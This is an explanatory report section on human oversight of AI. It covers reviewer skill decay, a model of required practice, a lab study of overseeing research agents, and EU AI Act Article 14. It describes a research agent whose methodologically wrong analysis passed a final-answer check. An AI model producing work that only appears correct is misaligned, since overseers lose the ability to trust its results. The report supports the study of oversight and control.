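Reviewers may also forget how to do the work. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The lawyer may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. The article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, but does not measure how quickly the skill fades.

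*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need. In its basic version, people learn when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and their skill fades when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's error rate, φ is how much a person learns from a case the AI gets wrong, and γ is how quickly skill fades. If γ is a tenth of φ, people need to work on half the cases when the AI errs 10% of the time, and on 91% when it errs 1% of the time. The paper's extreme example is radiology, where doctors would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI, which would remove most of the reason for using it.

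These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers a version in which they learn something from checking right answers. It notes that better AI still increases the practice required, unless people learn as much from those checks as from failures. But the increase can be small. If they learn half as much, the required share in the same example rises only from about 15% to 17%. Judging how serious the problem is requires measuring what reviewers learn from routine cases.

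### Overseeing agents

An AI agent is harder to oversee when it carries out a long task than when it gives a single answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. They concluded that people can step in effectively only if they understand what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Many products let people pause an agent but don't give them enough information to know when they should.

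In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted range and the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they examined the steps, they found it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An audit of final answers alone would have missed the error until the agent used a less typical fly.

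Reading everything an agent does is seldom practical. Passi and Singh mention a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. A well-chosen summary can be far more useful. A researcher in the laboratory checked an analysis by looking at a simple plot of the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they did not, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong.

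The plot could not reveal every mistake. If the agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame and the plot would still look normal. The researchers also knew what a correct analysis should look like, so the study is less useful as a guide to work that no person understands.

Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight. Deployers should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and builders should make it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Otherwise overseers become what researchers call "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

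### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, migration and criminal justice. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

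- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the act, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes that it took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk obligations. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Standards bodies have published only one of the technical standards meant to help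 companies comply with the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management.

It is unclear whether a reviewer who cannot judge a case would satisfy Article 14. Jain and colleagues believe effective oversight under the article requires complementarity, but the article does not mention accuracy or require the overseer to outperform the system. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks and context, which could allow the overseer to be someone who audits samples, watches for unusual behaviour and can stop the system, even if they cannot work out each answer.

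A reviewer who approves every output without understanding it is much harder to defend, because they can override the system but have no basis for deciding when to. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the World Economic Forum article notes that regulators do not accept a token human review as a way to avoid this restriction.

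Enforcement will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that proving automation bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is often impossible. Developers might also think that displaying a warning is enough to meet their duty to make overseers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the article may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if people sometimes wrongly overrule the system. If so, a loss of accuracy would not by itself show that the oversight had failed.

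For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose the system's matches are right 99% of the time, and each person independently makes the wrong call 10% of the time. Both will confirm 81% of the true matches and 1% of the false ones, so about 99.99% of confirmed matches will be right. The rule discards many true matches to avoid acting on false ones. This can be worthwhile even though each person is less accurate than the system, but only if the two people don't tend to make the same errors and don't simply accept the system's matches.

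### Deciding cases or setting goals and auditing

Those who want people to keep deciding cases worry that humans will otherwise have formal control but be unable to use it. The World Economic Forum article argues that overseers should have to show they can override the system, and that they lose this ability without practice. Deciding cases also teaches people what their goals mean. A hospital board may approve a rule for dividing up a waiting list and realise it is unfair only when it sees which patients the rule excludes.

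However, when a human introduces errors, the people affected by the decision suffer for them. If a doctor's overrides make diagnoses worse, patients are harmed so that the doctor can stay in practice. Some would move people to other work. Wharton, for example, recommends that people decide when to trust AI rather than monitor it constantly. Jain and colleagues want to keep people involved but expect their role to change. Even if AI takes over rating other AI systems, people may still write the rules it follows and supply the judgments used to test it.

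Setting goals and auditing also have weaknesses. Written goals leave gaps, and a capable system may meet them in ways nobody wanted. Audits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise errors. People who have not decided a case for years may lose that ability, and in fields without good checkers, audits may have nothing else to rely on.

An organisation can reduce the conflict by having people decide a small random sample of cases before they see the system's answer. It would still act on the system's answer unless a closer look at a disagreement showed that the person was right. This takes people's time, but it keeps them in practice without making decisions less accurate. The sample also shows how often people and the system disagree and, where the outcome later becomes known, which of them was right. If people are right often enough on some kind of case, the organisation can return those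 cases to them.
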